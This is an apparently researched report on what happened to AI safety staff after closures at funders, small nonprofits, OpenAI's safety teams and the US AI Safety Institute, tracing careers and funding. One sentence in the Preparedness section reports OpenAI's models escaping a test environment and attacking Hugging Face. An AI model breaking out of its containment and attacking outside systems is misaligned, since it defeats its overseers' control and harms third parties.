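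Planning a closure doesn't give other funders more money, so their ability to help probably matters at least as much as how a fund closes. If the Long-Term Future Fund had closed in November 2022 with the same careful announcement, its applicants would have joined the other applicants to Open Philanthropy during the pause. If the Future Fund had failed in 2026, more funders could have helped, though $160 million would still have been a lot to find at short notice.

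A successor helps most when it opens before the old fund stops paying and accepts the same kinds of work. Kairos seems to meet both conditions for most of the university groups. The Transformative AI Fund meets them for current applicants, but it opened too late for people whose grants ran out in 2025. It is also too new to judge by results, since its first quarterly report isn't due until the end of 2026.

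The 2025 group would be the best to trace. The old fund's public database should show who received a grant for their own research in 2023 or 2024, and whether they received another. Their later work would show how many found a different funder, took a job in the field or left it. The Future Fund's grantees would be harder to follow, because only archived copies of the fund's website remain. Some grantees may also have wanted to avoid attention while the estate's lawyers were looking for money to reclaim.

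## Do staff of small nonprofits find new posts in the field?

Many people at small AI safety nonprofits don't do research but advise newcomers, run events, raise money or lobby legislators. AI Safety Support, Arkose and the Center for AI Policy mostly did this kind of work, and all three stopped most of it between about 2023 and mid-2025, at least partly for lack of money. Later posts are known for very few of their former staff. One organizer stayed in the field, one communications director left it, and the head of AI Safety Support seems to have stayed. These three cases are too few to show whether non-research staff stay as often as researchers do.

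### AI Safety Support: the hosting outlived the advice

AI Safety Support helped people who wanted to work in the field but knew nobody in it. It offered advice, free health coaching, a newsletter and a Slack workspace for discussing alignment. It also hosted outside projects through fiscal sponsorship. One commenter on the closing notice wrote that people close to the field's inner circles were less likely to see why anyone needed these services. If that is right, funders may have undervalued them, since funders are usually well connected.

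The charity's budget and staff size are not public. Its head announced the pause some time after it began, so the staff presumably knew long before the public did.

The Long-Term Future Fund still hadn't decided on the charity's application when the charity ran out of money. The charity's head did not learn until a few days after the announcement that the fund was short of money too. By then a grant would not have helped, because the head did not want to be in charge the next time the charity needed funding.

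The projects it hosted fared better than its own programmes. The legal charity still existed, and its head said it would keep supporting several other projects, which the head didn't name, and that none of them should be affected. Hosting probably survived because hosted projects can bring their own grants, while free coaching needs a donor. The Slack workspace also stayed open, and the volunteer group AI Safety Quest took on several of the charity's duties. But the charity lost at least one plan. A commenter had discussed with it whether it could start sponsoring UK work visas within a year or two, and said the pause might affect their decision to move there.

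The organization's head went on to a new project, Ashgro. A commenter mentioned it as a consolation for the loss of the old services, which suggests that Ashgro serves the same field. Nobody else on the staff has been traced, and without a head count we can't calculate even the widest possible range for the share who found new posts in the field.

### Arkose: good feedback from half the people it called

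Arkose tried to bring experienced machine-learning professionals into technical safety research. Its staff emailed 200 to 500 of them each week, and about 2.3% responded. Between December 2023 and June 2025, staff held one-on-one calls with 311 people. A typical call lasted 37 minutes and covered the risks from AI, research related to the person's expertise, and jobs or funding they could apply for. Arkose could also introduce people to 41 expert advisers. Of the people it called, 114 set goals for a later check-in.

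About 162 of these 311 professionals (52%) gave feedback, and Arkose reported that 78% of them, or about 126, said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. The true share among all 311 could be anywhere from 41%, if the call did nothing for those who didn't answer, to 89%, if it helped all of them.

People also gave this feedback right after the call, when they could report enthusiasm but had not yet changed jobs. Arkose asked them again after six months, which is a better test, but out of caution about privacy it did not publish individual successes. Its results are therefore hard for outsiders to judge, though it could have shown funders more in private.

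When a reader asked why funders had turned it down, Arkose could only guess that they might fear that clumsy outreach would put senior people off AI safety. It had little funding left and no clear idea of what to change, so it chose to close rather than redesign its work to suit them. It expected its reading list, list of opportunities and database of researchers to stay online with fewer updates.

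Arkose published no budget or staff list with its closing post, and no record of how much notice its staff had. None of the staff has been traced to a later job, so the share who stayed in the field is unknown.

### The Center for AI Policy: ten posts and a month's notice

The Center for AI Policy is much better documented because Jason Green-Lowe published its finances and its team's work histories while trying to save it. It launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics, and did not reach its full size of ten until January 2025.

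The Center wanted Congress to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI systems, and to let a small government office block any system it found unsatisfactory. In two years its staff had 406 meetings with congressional offices, held eight briefings that reached more than 150 congressional staffers, and brought university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks. Three offices accepted the Center's edits to draft bills, but none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress. A former staff member, whose post-mortem argued for more AI safety advocacy, was more cautious and wrote that the Center's impact was mostly unknown.

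The Center for AI Policy needed at least $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance. The Center said its support came mainly from individual donors, with seed money through an organization sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a former Skype engineer. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its income fell by more than half, and when Green-Lowe appealed for help that May, it had about $150,000 left.

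The Center for AI Policy had laid off most of its staff by June, after about a month's public notice. It kept a small reserve to review draft legislation and to support its Policy Advocacy Network, which trains young people interested in AI safety.

### Do funders favour research over advocacy?

In a seven-part series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe argued that funders pay for too much research and too little advocacy, and he thought the Center had suffered as a result. He estimated from public staff pages that the US field had the equivalent of about 203 full-time governance researchers and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out the Center's own ten staff because he expected them all to need jobs in other fields soon.

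Green-Lowe's main argument was that research on AI policy matters only if somebody takes it to legislators, so each extra researcher adds little while there are few advocates. In the same way, a surveyor is very useful to 1,000 builders, but a lone builder gains more from a second builder than from a surveyor. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted in detail or promoted.

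The argument holds only if legislators would act if more people explained the risks to them. If Congress is deadlocked, or if the existing proposals are poor, more advocates may achieve little. The ratio also leaves out any advocacy that researchers do. Green-Lowe tested this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective as professionals, and still found almost three researchers for every advocate.

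He then counted the staff of five large AI safety funders and arrived at the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and 5 political experts. He suspected that the researchers preferred to fund people like themselves. The count depends on his own weights (for instance, he counted several years of borderline political experience as half an expert), and he was judging the credentials of funders that had mostly turned him down. Still, the imbalance is large enough that it would probably remain under somewhat different weights.

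The post-mortem's author similarly complained about funding, estimating that direct advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety money. The 90% confidence interval was wide, from 1% to 15%, because funders don't publish all their grants. The author also noted that more than ten fellowships train people for AI safety research, but none trains them directly for advocacy.

Tax law explains part of the gap. The Center was a 501(c)(4), a kind of US nonprofit that can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. Many foundations can't give to such groups. A commenter on a later post, *stop donating to ai safety research*, pointed out that some advocacy groups, including MIRI, have the more favourable 501(c)(3) status. The author agreed that the difference between research and advocacy matters more, but thought tax status was still a useful guide to who else could fund a group.

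### What the funders and critics answered

Some funders told Green-Lowe that politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety. Open Philanthropy said it respected the policy thinking of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) and considered CAIP's lobbying record better than it had first believed. But it had "doubts about CAIP's political aptitudes" and thought CAIP was better at developing policy and educating people, which an ordinary nonprofit could do. It also said that several other groups were doing great work and that there weren't enough donors for all of them.

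Longview Philanthropy praised the Center and said it had more promising policy projects than its donors could fund. A grant recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had backed the Center before, said much the same. But a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund thought the Center was confusing the danger of human extinction with the lesser problem of unreliable software, and might become less frank to gain political influence. Green-Lowe replied by citing three recent articles in which the Center had warned openly of extinction, but the manager did not respond to them directly.

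These replies are hard to check. Green-Lowe complained that no funder had told him how many meetings or amended bills it expected for its money, and said he might have turned the job down if he had known. The long-term fund's manager replied that no functioning fund had formal criteria. But a funder can judge correctly without a scoring system, and Open Philanthropy's doubts about political skill are specific enough to matter for a lobbying organization.

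The former staff member's account partly supports those doubts. Several people told the author that hiring too quickly was probably the Center's worst mistake. It put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and left the Center short of technical expertise. A restructuring fixed only part of this. Staff also disagreed about the Center's direction, which contributed to two founding members leaving early. The author at first blamed funders' attitudes to advocacy but later gave more weight to the Center's own errors.

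Green-Lowe acknowledged that he had hired people as fast as he could find good candidates, but maintained that ten staff was a modest number given the money available in 2024. He had also tried offering lower salaries that year, but found that the candidates they attracted tended to have "serious and obvious problems".

One commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal argued that funders usually know more than the public about an organization but have strong reasons to keep criticism private. If eight of them have declined, the commenter wrote, a small donor who reads only the organization's own case should suspect that it leaves something out. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted a specific criticism if anyone had offered one. Another commenter suspected, with little confidence, that funders with ties to AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down. Tallinn is a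 counterexample, since he was an early investor in Anthropic and helped pay for the Center.

### Where the Center's staff went

Green-Lowe named eleven people who worked at the Center in early 2025, plus a bookkeeper from an outside firm. Marc Ross, the communications director, left in May, the month of the appeal, to write a book on globalization, so he counts as an exit. The timing doesn't show that he left because of the shortage of money.

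Ivan Torres, who organized volunteers, was still the contact for the Policy Advocacy Network after the closure, so he counts as having stayed in the field. Green-Lowe continued to review legislation and said he would return full-time if someone paid for it, which implies he had no full-time safety post at the time. His main job since then is unconfirmed.

| Team | People | Stayed | Left | Unresolved | Share that stayed |
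|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government relations | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0% to 100% |
| Policy | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0% to 100% |
| Communications and organizing | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% to 67% |
| Director and operations | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0% to 100% |
| All | 11 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9% to 91% |

The only team with a useful range has three people. The post-mortem's author doesn't change the count, having described plans to donate to advocacy and help a successor, but no new job. According to the Center's website, many of its key people would have been "delighted to return" if it found money. That suggests they hadn't lost interest in the work, though the claim comes from an organization asking for donations.

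### Do researchers have better chances?

Green-Lowe's head count gives a rough idea of how many openings a displaced advocate might find. If a tenth of the posts in his estimate fell vacant each year, there would be about 20 openings for researchers and 6 for advocates. Ten advocates who lost their jobs in the same month would outnumber a year's openings in advocacy, whereas ten researchers would fill only about half of the openings in research.

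The advocates' likely employers were short of money too. The post-mortem describes seven other advocacy groups, five of which were looking for funding. But the number of vacancies alone doesn't show whether advocates had a harder time finding work than researchers, because the research fellowships produce far more competitors for each research job. Some people told the author that the real shortage was of skilled advocates whom funders could trust. If so, three people from the Center with a decade or more of experience on Capitol Hill should have been in demand, unless its reputation counted against them.

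Lobbyists and communications staff can also find work outside AI, but the Center closed at a bad time for that. In June 2025, Green-Lowe observed that Washington was full of Democrats whose party had lost power, moderate Republicans who no longer fitted in with their party, and civil servants who had lost their jobs. He meant this as good news for funders who wanted to hire, but his own staff had to compete with those people for jobs both inside the field and outside it.

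Operations staff seem to have more options in the field than advisers do. Every nonprofit needs somebody to manage its money, and the head of AI Safety Support, a charity that hosted other people's projects, could move on to another project. An adviser who specialized in introducing machine-learning professionals to safety research has fewer obvious employers. One reader of Arkose's notice knew of no other group doing the same thing. A university careers office might value the skill, but moving there would count as leaving the field.

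The known outcomes don't show which of these possibilities is right. Of the staff Ough named at the Future of Humanity Institute in early 2024, 40% to 80% stayed in the field, a range that falls within the Center's 9% to 91%. The Center's lobbyists may be easier to trace than its other staff, because US law requires public filings to name registered lobbyists. Those filings would show whether any of the three had started lobbying for another AI safety group, but not whether they had taken a job without lobbying.

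### What a rescue would have cost

After thinking overnight about Green-Lowe's appeal, one reader gave the Center $10,000, enough to fund it for about two days. The Center also asked for between $50,000 and $400,000 through Manifund for a project on chemical and biological risks. Even $400,000 equalled only three months of its budget, and Manifund wasn't sure it could pass on that much, because it too could give only a limited amount to groups that lobby.

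Another reader wouldn't donate alone, because a donation achieves little if the organization closes anyway, and wanted a pledge that would take effect only if enough other people joined. Manifund's $50,000 minimum worked a little like that, but it would have kept the whole team employed for only about 11 days. A minimum of several hundred thousand dollars would have addressed the reader's concern better but been much harder to reach in a month.

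Restarting the Center would cost more than continuing it. After the layoffs, it sought about $150,000 a month for at least six months, a minimum of about $900,000. Some of that money would pay for replacing people who had since found other jobs, which would take around 80 hours of recruiting per person.

Apart Research, an AI safety nonprofit, also had to raise money at the last minute in 2025. It said that Open Philanthropy's reviews of its grants had lacked depth and that it had missed the chance to answer the funder's doubts. Neither the amount Apart raised nor the number of staff it kept is confirmed.

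Lightcone, whose pooled fund took over applications from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026, had also asked the public for support. Eli Rose, a grantmaker, spoke up for it publicly, an advantage the Center lacked. The commenter who warned small donors about private criticism cited this as the kind of reassurance that would have helped. The Center's funders could have offered it without spending anything, and Longview had already told Green-Lowe privately that the Center was doing good work. But no funder seems to have said so publicly before the money ran out.

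## Does a job at another AI company count as staying? Teams dissolved at OpenAI and cuts in government

OpenAI closed three teams that worked on AI safety or the company's mission between May 2024 and February 2026, and the Financial Times reported that it closed a fourth in July 2026. Most members seem to have stayed employed. OpenAI moved many of them to other teams, and some of the best known went to rival companies. So whether the field lost them depends largely on whether safety work at an AI company counts as staying in the field.

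### Superalignment

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI pledged 20% of its existing computing resources to the work and hoped to succeed within four years.

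OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, within days of Sutskever and Leike resigning in May 2024. According to Gizmodo, Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get enough computing power. The team apparently never received the promised 20%, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's members into other research projects, according to IBNS's *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models* (2024). John Schulman, another co-founder, took charge of the research. Three months later he left for Anthropic to deepen his "focus on AI alignment", so anyone who had transferred to his group lost a second leader that summer. Fortune (2025) reported that within another six months he had moved again, to a start-up founded by OpenAI's former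 technology chief, Mira Murati.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, estimated in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. By August 2024, about 16 remained. That is a loss of about 47%, though Obsolete later described it as more than half. The estimate includes people outside the Superalignment team, and Kokotajlo had left before many of the others did. OpenAI defended its safety record in a statement to Goldman but did not give its own number.

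"I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," Kokotajlo said. But he had friends still working on AGI safety at OpenAI, and some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Unlike FHI's researchers, most of the people Goldman names left after their team's leaders did, rather than over the preceding years.

### Where the authors of one paper went

An author list can partly replace a missing staff list. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) describe *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a joint project of the "Superalignment Generalization team". Its twelve authors include both team leaders. The list omits Superalignment members who worked on other projects, but nobody chose the names according to what happened to them later.

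The paper also shows what sort of work the team did. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, so the researchers studied a similar problem in which a weak AI model supervised a strong one. They trained a small model on correct answers, let it label new examples, and trained GPT-4 on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of GPT-4 on the correct answers. Their main measure was the share of the gap that the badly taught copy closed:

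performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct answers − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scored 60%, the student 75% and the well-taught copy 90%, the student would have recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was as weak as GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for confident predictions. The results were much poorer for predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, and no method worked consistently.

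In 2024, Leike went to Anthropic to continue his alignment research, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligent AI safely. Their positions in 2026 are unconfirmed.

Collin Burns, the first author, also went to Anthropic. In April 2026 the US government chose him to run its AI testing centre, then removed him within days. His current job is unconfirmed.

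Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu are on Goldman's list of people who had left OpenAI by August 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had earlier worked at the FTX Future Fund, had left by October. Obsolete then named him among those arguing that democracies must beat China to superhuman AI. The later jobs of all three are unconfirmed, as are those of Pavel Izmailov, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet and Manas Joglekar, some of whom may still be at OpenAI. Researchers usually list their employer on their papers, so a longer search could well settle most of these cases.

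### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, led a team that studied whether the company and the world were prepared to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI. He thought neither was. When he resigned in October 2024 after six years, OpenAI divided the team. Its economists, who had recently become a separate team, would move under the company's new chief economist, and the remaining members would join other teams.

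Brundage said he would have more impact as a policy researcher and advocate in the nonprofit sector. He thought a company could reasonably restrict what its staff published, but the limits had "become too much" for him. OpenAI offered to support his independent work. He planned to start or join a nonprofit and expected to work on AI policy for the rest of his career.

If Brundage carried out this plan, he moved from safety work at a company to safety work outside one. But his work since October 2024 is unconfirmed, so he counts as unresolved, like Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

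Some of the AGI Readiness team's projects went to Mission Alignment, a team under Joshua Achiam that OpenAI had created in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI later disbanded that team too and transferred its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that February that the company had confirmed the members had new roles. Any project that had moved there from AGI Readiness had therefore had its team disbanded twice in 16 months.

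Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist" but had left the company by August 2026. The heads of safety and ethics left at about the same time, along with several commercial executives. Critics saw the departures as further evidence that OpenAI was neglecting safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), however, cites an anonymous source who called the wider set of departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. The source didn't single out the safety staff, so the remark is weak evidence of why any of them left.

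All seven Mission Alignment employees moved to other teams within OpenAI. Anywhere from none to all of them may have left the safety field, depending on whether their new teams do safety work or build ordinary products. The number of people reassigned doesn't show how many still work on safety, but their new job titles would narrow the range.

### Preparedness

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in December 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models. At least three people led the team in less than three years.

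OpenAI moved the first head of its Preparedness team, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His replacement, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, announced in April 2025 that he was now "an intern" on a team working on healthcare applications of AI. He seemed pleased to be writing code again after many years as a manager. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the company had put all its safety governance under a staff committee led by Sandhini Agarwal.

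A later head of the Preparedness team, Dylan Scandinaro, arrived from Anthropic in February 2026. The Financial Times reported that the team closed at the end of July, but OpenAI said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A few weeks before the reported closure, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Neither side disputes that OpenAI had divided the work by type of risk. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) objected that no single team now had an overview. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, may be able to coordinate the work, but one manager isn't the same as a group that studies the risks together.

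The reports also differ on whether anyone lost a job. Dent wrote of "staff cuts", while Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have been dismissed. Both relied on the Financial Times, and neither gave a number. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Self-improving AI was one of the dangers his team had studied, so he counts as doing safety work at an AI company whichever report is right about the team.

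OpenAI's April 2025 statement makes the dispute less surprising. If several teams already shared the work more than a year before the reported closure, the Preparedness team may have had no clear end date.

### Why count a company job as staying?

A researcher who leaves one company's alignment team for another's often does much the same work. Leike kept working on alignment when he moved to Anthropic. It would be odd to say that he had left AI safety while counting a philosopher who switched from studying the far future to AI policy as having stayed.

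Companies also have better equipment. The weak-to-strong experiments needed access to GPT-4's training process, which OpenAI doesn't give to outsiders. The experiments used a range of related models, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The researchers noted that others could run similar experiments on any pair of weaker and stronger models. But outsiders with smaller models would not learn whether the results held for the most capable ones.

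However, this advantage depends on what managers allow safety staff to use. OpenAI had enormous computing resources, but by Leike's account the Superalignment team still had to struggle for a share of them. To judge whether a company job offers better conditions for research, one would need to know how much computing power the particular team gets.

People inside a company may also influence its decisions. In his farewell message, Brundage told colleagues that working at OpenAI was an "incredibly high impact opportunity" and that the company needed employees who cared about its mission. He argued elsewhere that culture matters especially at AI companies because regulation determines so few of their decisions.

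Obsolete's writer inferred from this that if a company's leaders can change their minds, a public resignation might pressure them but could also deter other safety-minded people from joining. If the leaders can't be persuaded, those people's absence matters little. Whether staying is better than leaving therefore depends on how open the leaders are to persuasion, which outsiders can hardly judge.

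### Why not count it?

Independent oversight requires people who can publish findings that a company would prefer to hide. Brundage left partly because he couldn't publish freely enough. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what researchers could say about the risks of AGI, and that this had a "chilling effect" on their work. He also warned that employees' incentives and the majority's views shape what seems reasonable inside a company.

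Working at a company also doesn't guarantee that someone can see what it is doing. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that they could never really tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. Employees who object publicly can also lose their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 after they objected publicly, although it said the reason was a breach of trust.

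Researchers who left OpenAI for an independent organization could still be barred from criticising it. From at least 2019 until Kokotajlo helped expose the practice in May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it if they wanted to keep the company shares they had already earned. Those shares were often most of their pay.

Outside testers are not fully independent, since AI developers can limit their access or stop using them. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that letting companies police their own models weakens independent checks on harm. On that view, hiring more safety researchers at the companies can't make up for a shortage of researchers outside them.

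Another objection is that safety research may speed up AI development. According to Goldman, people working on AGI safety produced some of the most effective ways to stop today's models from writing malware or using racist language. These methods make the models safer and also easier to sell. The weak-to-strong paper shows the same overlap. Its subtitle refers to eliciting "strong capabilities", and a method that gets better work from a model despite poor training labels would be useful to any AI company.

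Safety researchers have also started their own companies. Gizmodo reports that safety concerns led Dario and Daniela Amodei to found Anthropic in 2021 with nine other former OpenAI employees. By 2026 Anthropic was competing hard with OpenAI, and ETV Bharat reported that its annual revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May. Sutskever's company may become another competitor.

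A defender of company jobs could reply that OpenAI would have had competitors anyway, and that it's better for one of them to be founded by people worried about safety. That may be true, but nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. Anthropic's alignment researchers could also be making its models safer while its success pushes rivals to move faster.

Jacob Coxon's resignation complicates both positions. He left Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to the danger then surged, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, campaigns on these risks. Coxon could speak freely after leaving, but people probably listened to him because he had worked at Anthropic.

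I think the two sides are mostly answering different questions, and one percentage can't cover both. A safety job at an AI company should count as staying if the question is whether the field lost a researcher to a closure, but not if the question is whether enough people outside the companies can check them.

### How the rule changes the count

The leaders of the four OpenAI teams are easier to trace than their staff. The table lists the leaders' latest known work. It omits Schulman because he took over Superalignment's research only after the team had ended.

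| Person | Team led | Latest known work | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Superalignment | Alignment research at Anthropic (2024) | Safety work at an AI company |
| Ilya Sutskever | Superalignment | Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Safety work at an AI company |
| Miles Brundage | AGI Readiness | Planned to do policy work at a nonprofit (2024) | Unresolved |
| Joshua Achiam | Mission Alignment | Left OpenAI (2026) | Unresolved |
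| Aleksander Mądry | Preparedness | AI reasoning at OpenAI (2024) | Other work at an AI company |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Preparedness | Healthcare applications at OpenAI (2025) | Other work at an AI company |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Preparedness | Implications of self-improving AI at OpenAI (2026) | Safety work at an AI company |

Whether Sutskever still does safety work is debatable, because his company aims to build superintelligence, which many people in AI safety would call the source of the danger. I count him as doing safety work for the same reason I count Stuart Armstrong of FHI, who co-founded a start-up trying to build safe AI. The next table applies all three rules to the team leaders and to the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors, and also shows the result if Sutskever's job doesn't count. Of the twelve, only Leike and Sutskever have a known destination. Both are also among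 the team leaders, so adding the two cohorts together would count them twice.

| Cohort | Which company safety jobs count as staying | Stayed | Left | Unresolved | Share that stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 team leaders | All | 3 | 2 | 2 | 43% to 71% |
| 7 team leaders | All except Safe Superintelligence | 2 | 3 | 2 | 29% to 57% |
| 7 team leaders | None | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0% to 29% |
| 12 authors | All | 2 | 0 | 10 | 17% to 100% |
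| 12 authors | All except Safe Superintelligence | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8% to 92% |
| 12 authors | None | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0% to 83% |

For the team leaders, the choice of rule matters more than the missing information. Even if Brundage and Achiam both do safety work outside AI companies, the share who stayed under the strictest rule is only 29%, below the lowest possible share when all company safety jobs count. At FHI, by contrast, the two ranges for the five best-known researchers met at 60%.

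The share that stayed also depends on who is included. Mądry and Candela changed jobs while the Preparedness team still existed, so neither move clearly resulted from its reported closure. Without them, the share would be between 60% and 100% if jobs at AI companies count as staying, and between 0% and 40% if they don't.

The strictest rule also gives odd results for people who started at a company. If safety work at OpenAI doesn't count as part of the field, none of these seven were in the field when they led their teams. OpenAI could close all its safety teams and the field would lose no one, while Brundage's move to a nonprofit would count as a gain. An OpenAI cohort therefore starts at 0%, so a later 0% doesn't show that anyone left. The rule makes more sense for FHI, whose researchers all began outside the companies.

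Company jobs also change quickly, so a count that includes them goes out of date sooner. Schulman spent about six months at Anthropic. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's former safety lead, left in November 2024 and joined Murati's start-up too. In *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, Brandom (2026) noted that Anthropic was still drawing alignment researchers from OpenAI, including Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead. The next month, Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. When researchers move between companies, one can announce new safety staff without increasing the number of people in the field.

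### The US AI Safety Institute

The US Department of Commerce created the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023. Elizabeth Kelly was its director in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

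It is unclear how many of the US AI Safety Institute's staff faced dismissal, or how many lost their jobs in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute* mentions 73 layoffs and the departure of the director, Kelly, before the institute changed its name that June. The layoff figure is unverified and may cover all of NIST, which is far larger. Kelly's next post is unconfirmed.

The new name was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* doesn't mention staff cuts. Lutnick complained that governments had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." He still wanted the centre to test AI systems for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also compare American and foreign AI,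 look for hidden malicious behaviour in rival countries' systems, and oppose foreign regulation he considered unnecessary.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called this the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Later evidence partly supports him. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reported that both governments' testers had worked with the company's systems at several stages of development, and that it valued their national security expertise. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* similarly describes a group of scientists with machine learning expertise.

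But the counting rule is based on people's present work, so an employee who once tested models for catastrophic risks and now opposes foreign regulations would count as having left AI safety, even without changing employers. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the staff's duties before and after the change.

The departures of its leaders in 2026 are better documented. The government chose Burns as director in April but soon replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Chris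 Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that Burns lost the post after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic.

The administration gave no reason for Fall's resignation that July, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. Fall's next job is unconfirmed. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026. The Associated Press has since reported further departures without naming who left, so it isn't certain he is still there.

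Christiano's move shows that researchers don't only go from independent bodies to companies. Burns tried to make the same move and seems to have failed because of his previous employer. If the government won't accept people who have worked at a particular company, a job there may disqualify researchers from the oversight jobs that critics of company work most want filled.

The government would also need the money to hire them. Transformer estimates that CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, counting a share of a two-year loan on top of its usual $10 million. Its British counterpart had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Recent safety reports from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses found by the British testers but none found by CAISI.

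In June 2026, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so its researchers may be independent of the companies and still unable to warn the public. They count as staying under even the strictest version of the counting rule, because they do safety work outside AI companies. But they can't provide much of the public scrutiny that version is meant to protect.

In the summer of 2026, a House committee considered a bill that would give the centre a firmer legal basis and raise its funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought this would let it do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". A more ambitious draft bill would authorize $100 million, but it had little chance of passing in that Congress.

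## Did the closure cause the exits? Comparison with ordinary turnover

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI lost about 14 of its roughly 30 AGI safety researchers in 2024. Some of them would probably have left that year even if the company had kept its Superalignment team. Measuring how many exits a closure causes requires comparing the people it affected with similar people whose organization survived. Nobody seems to have done this for AI safety, but economists have done it for biomedical laboratories whose grants arrived late and for drug companies that were taken over. They found that such shocks push people out, though the biomedical figures suggest that most of those who left would have left anyway.

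### What a list of destinations leaves out

Scientists leave their fields at a high rate even when their institutions stay open. Taylor's *Scientists Don't Stay for Long in Their Jobs Anymore* reports a study in which about half of the people who entered a scientific discipline left within five years, compared with 35 years in the 1960s. If people leave at a constant rate, a half-life of five years means that about 13% leave each year and 24% within two years. So if about a quarter of an institute's young researchers left for other fields within two years of its closure, that would be similar to ordinary turnover in science.

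That benchmark is rough because it covers new entrants, who probably leave more often than established staff. Pacific Standard's *Academic Scientists Are Fleeing Universities for the Private Sector*, an account of the same study of more than 100,000 scientists, also describes the departures as exits from academic life, so some of those who left may have continued their research in industry.

The staff who remain when a troubled organization closes may also be unusual. If the people with the best alternatives left earlier, the rest will have trouble finding another safety job, and counting exits only from the closing date will exaggerate the closure's effect. The count will understate the effect if the least committed left earlier, because the remaining staff will be unusually determined to stay in the field.

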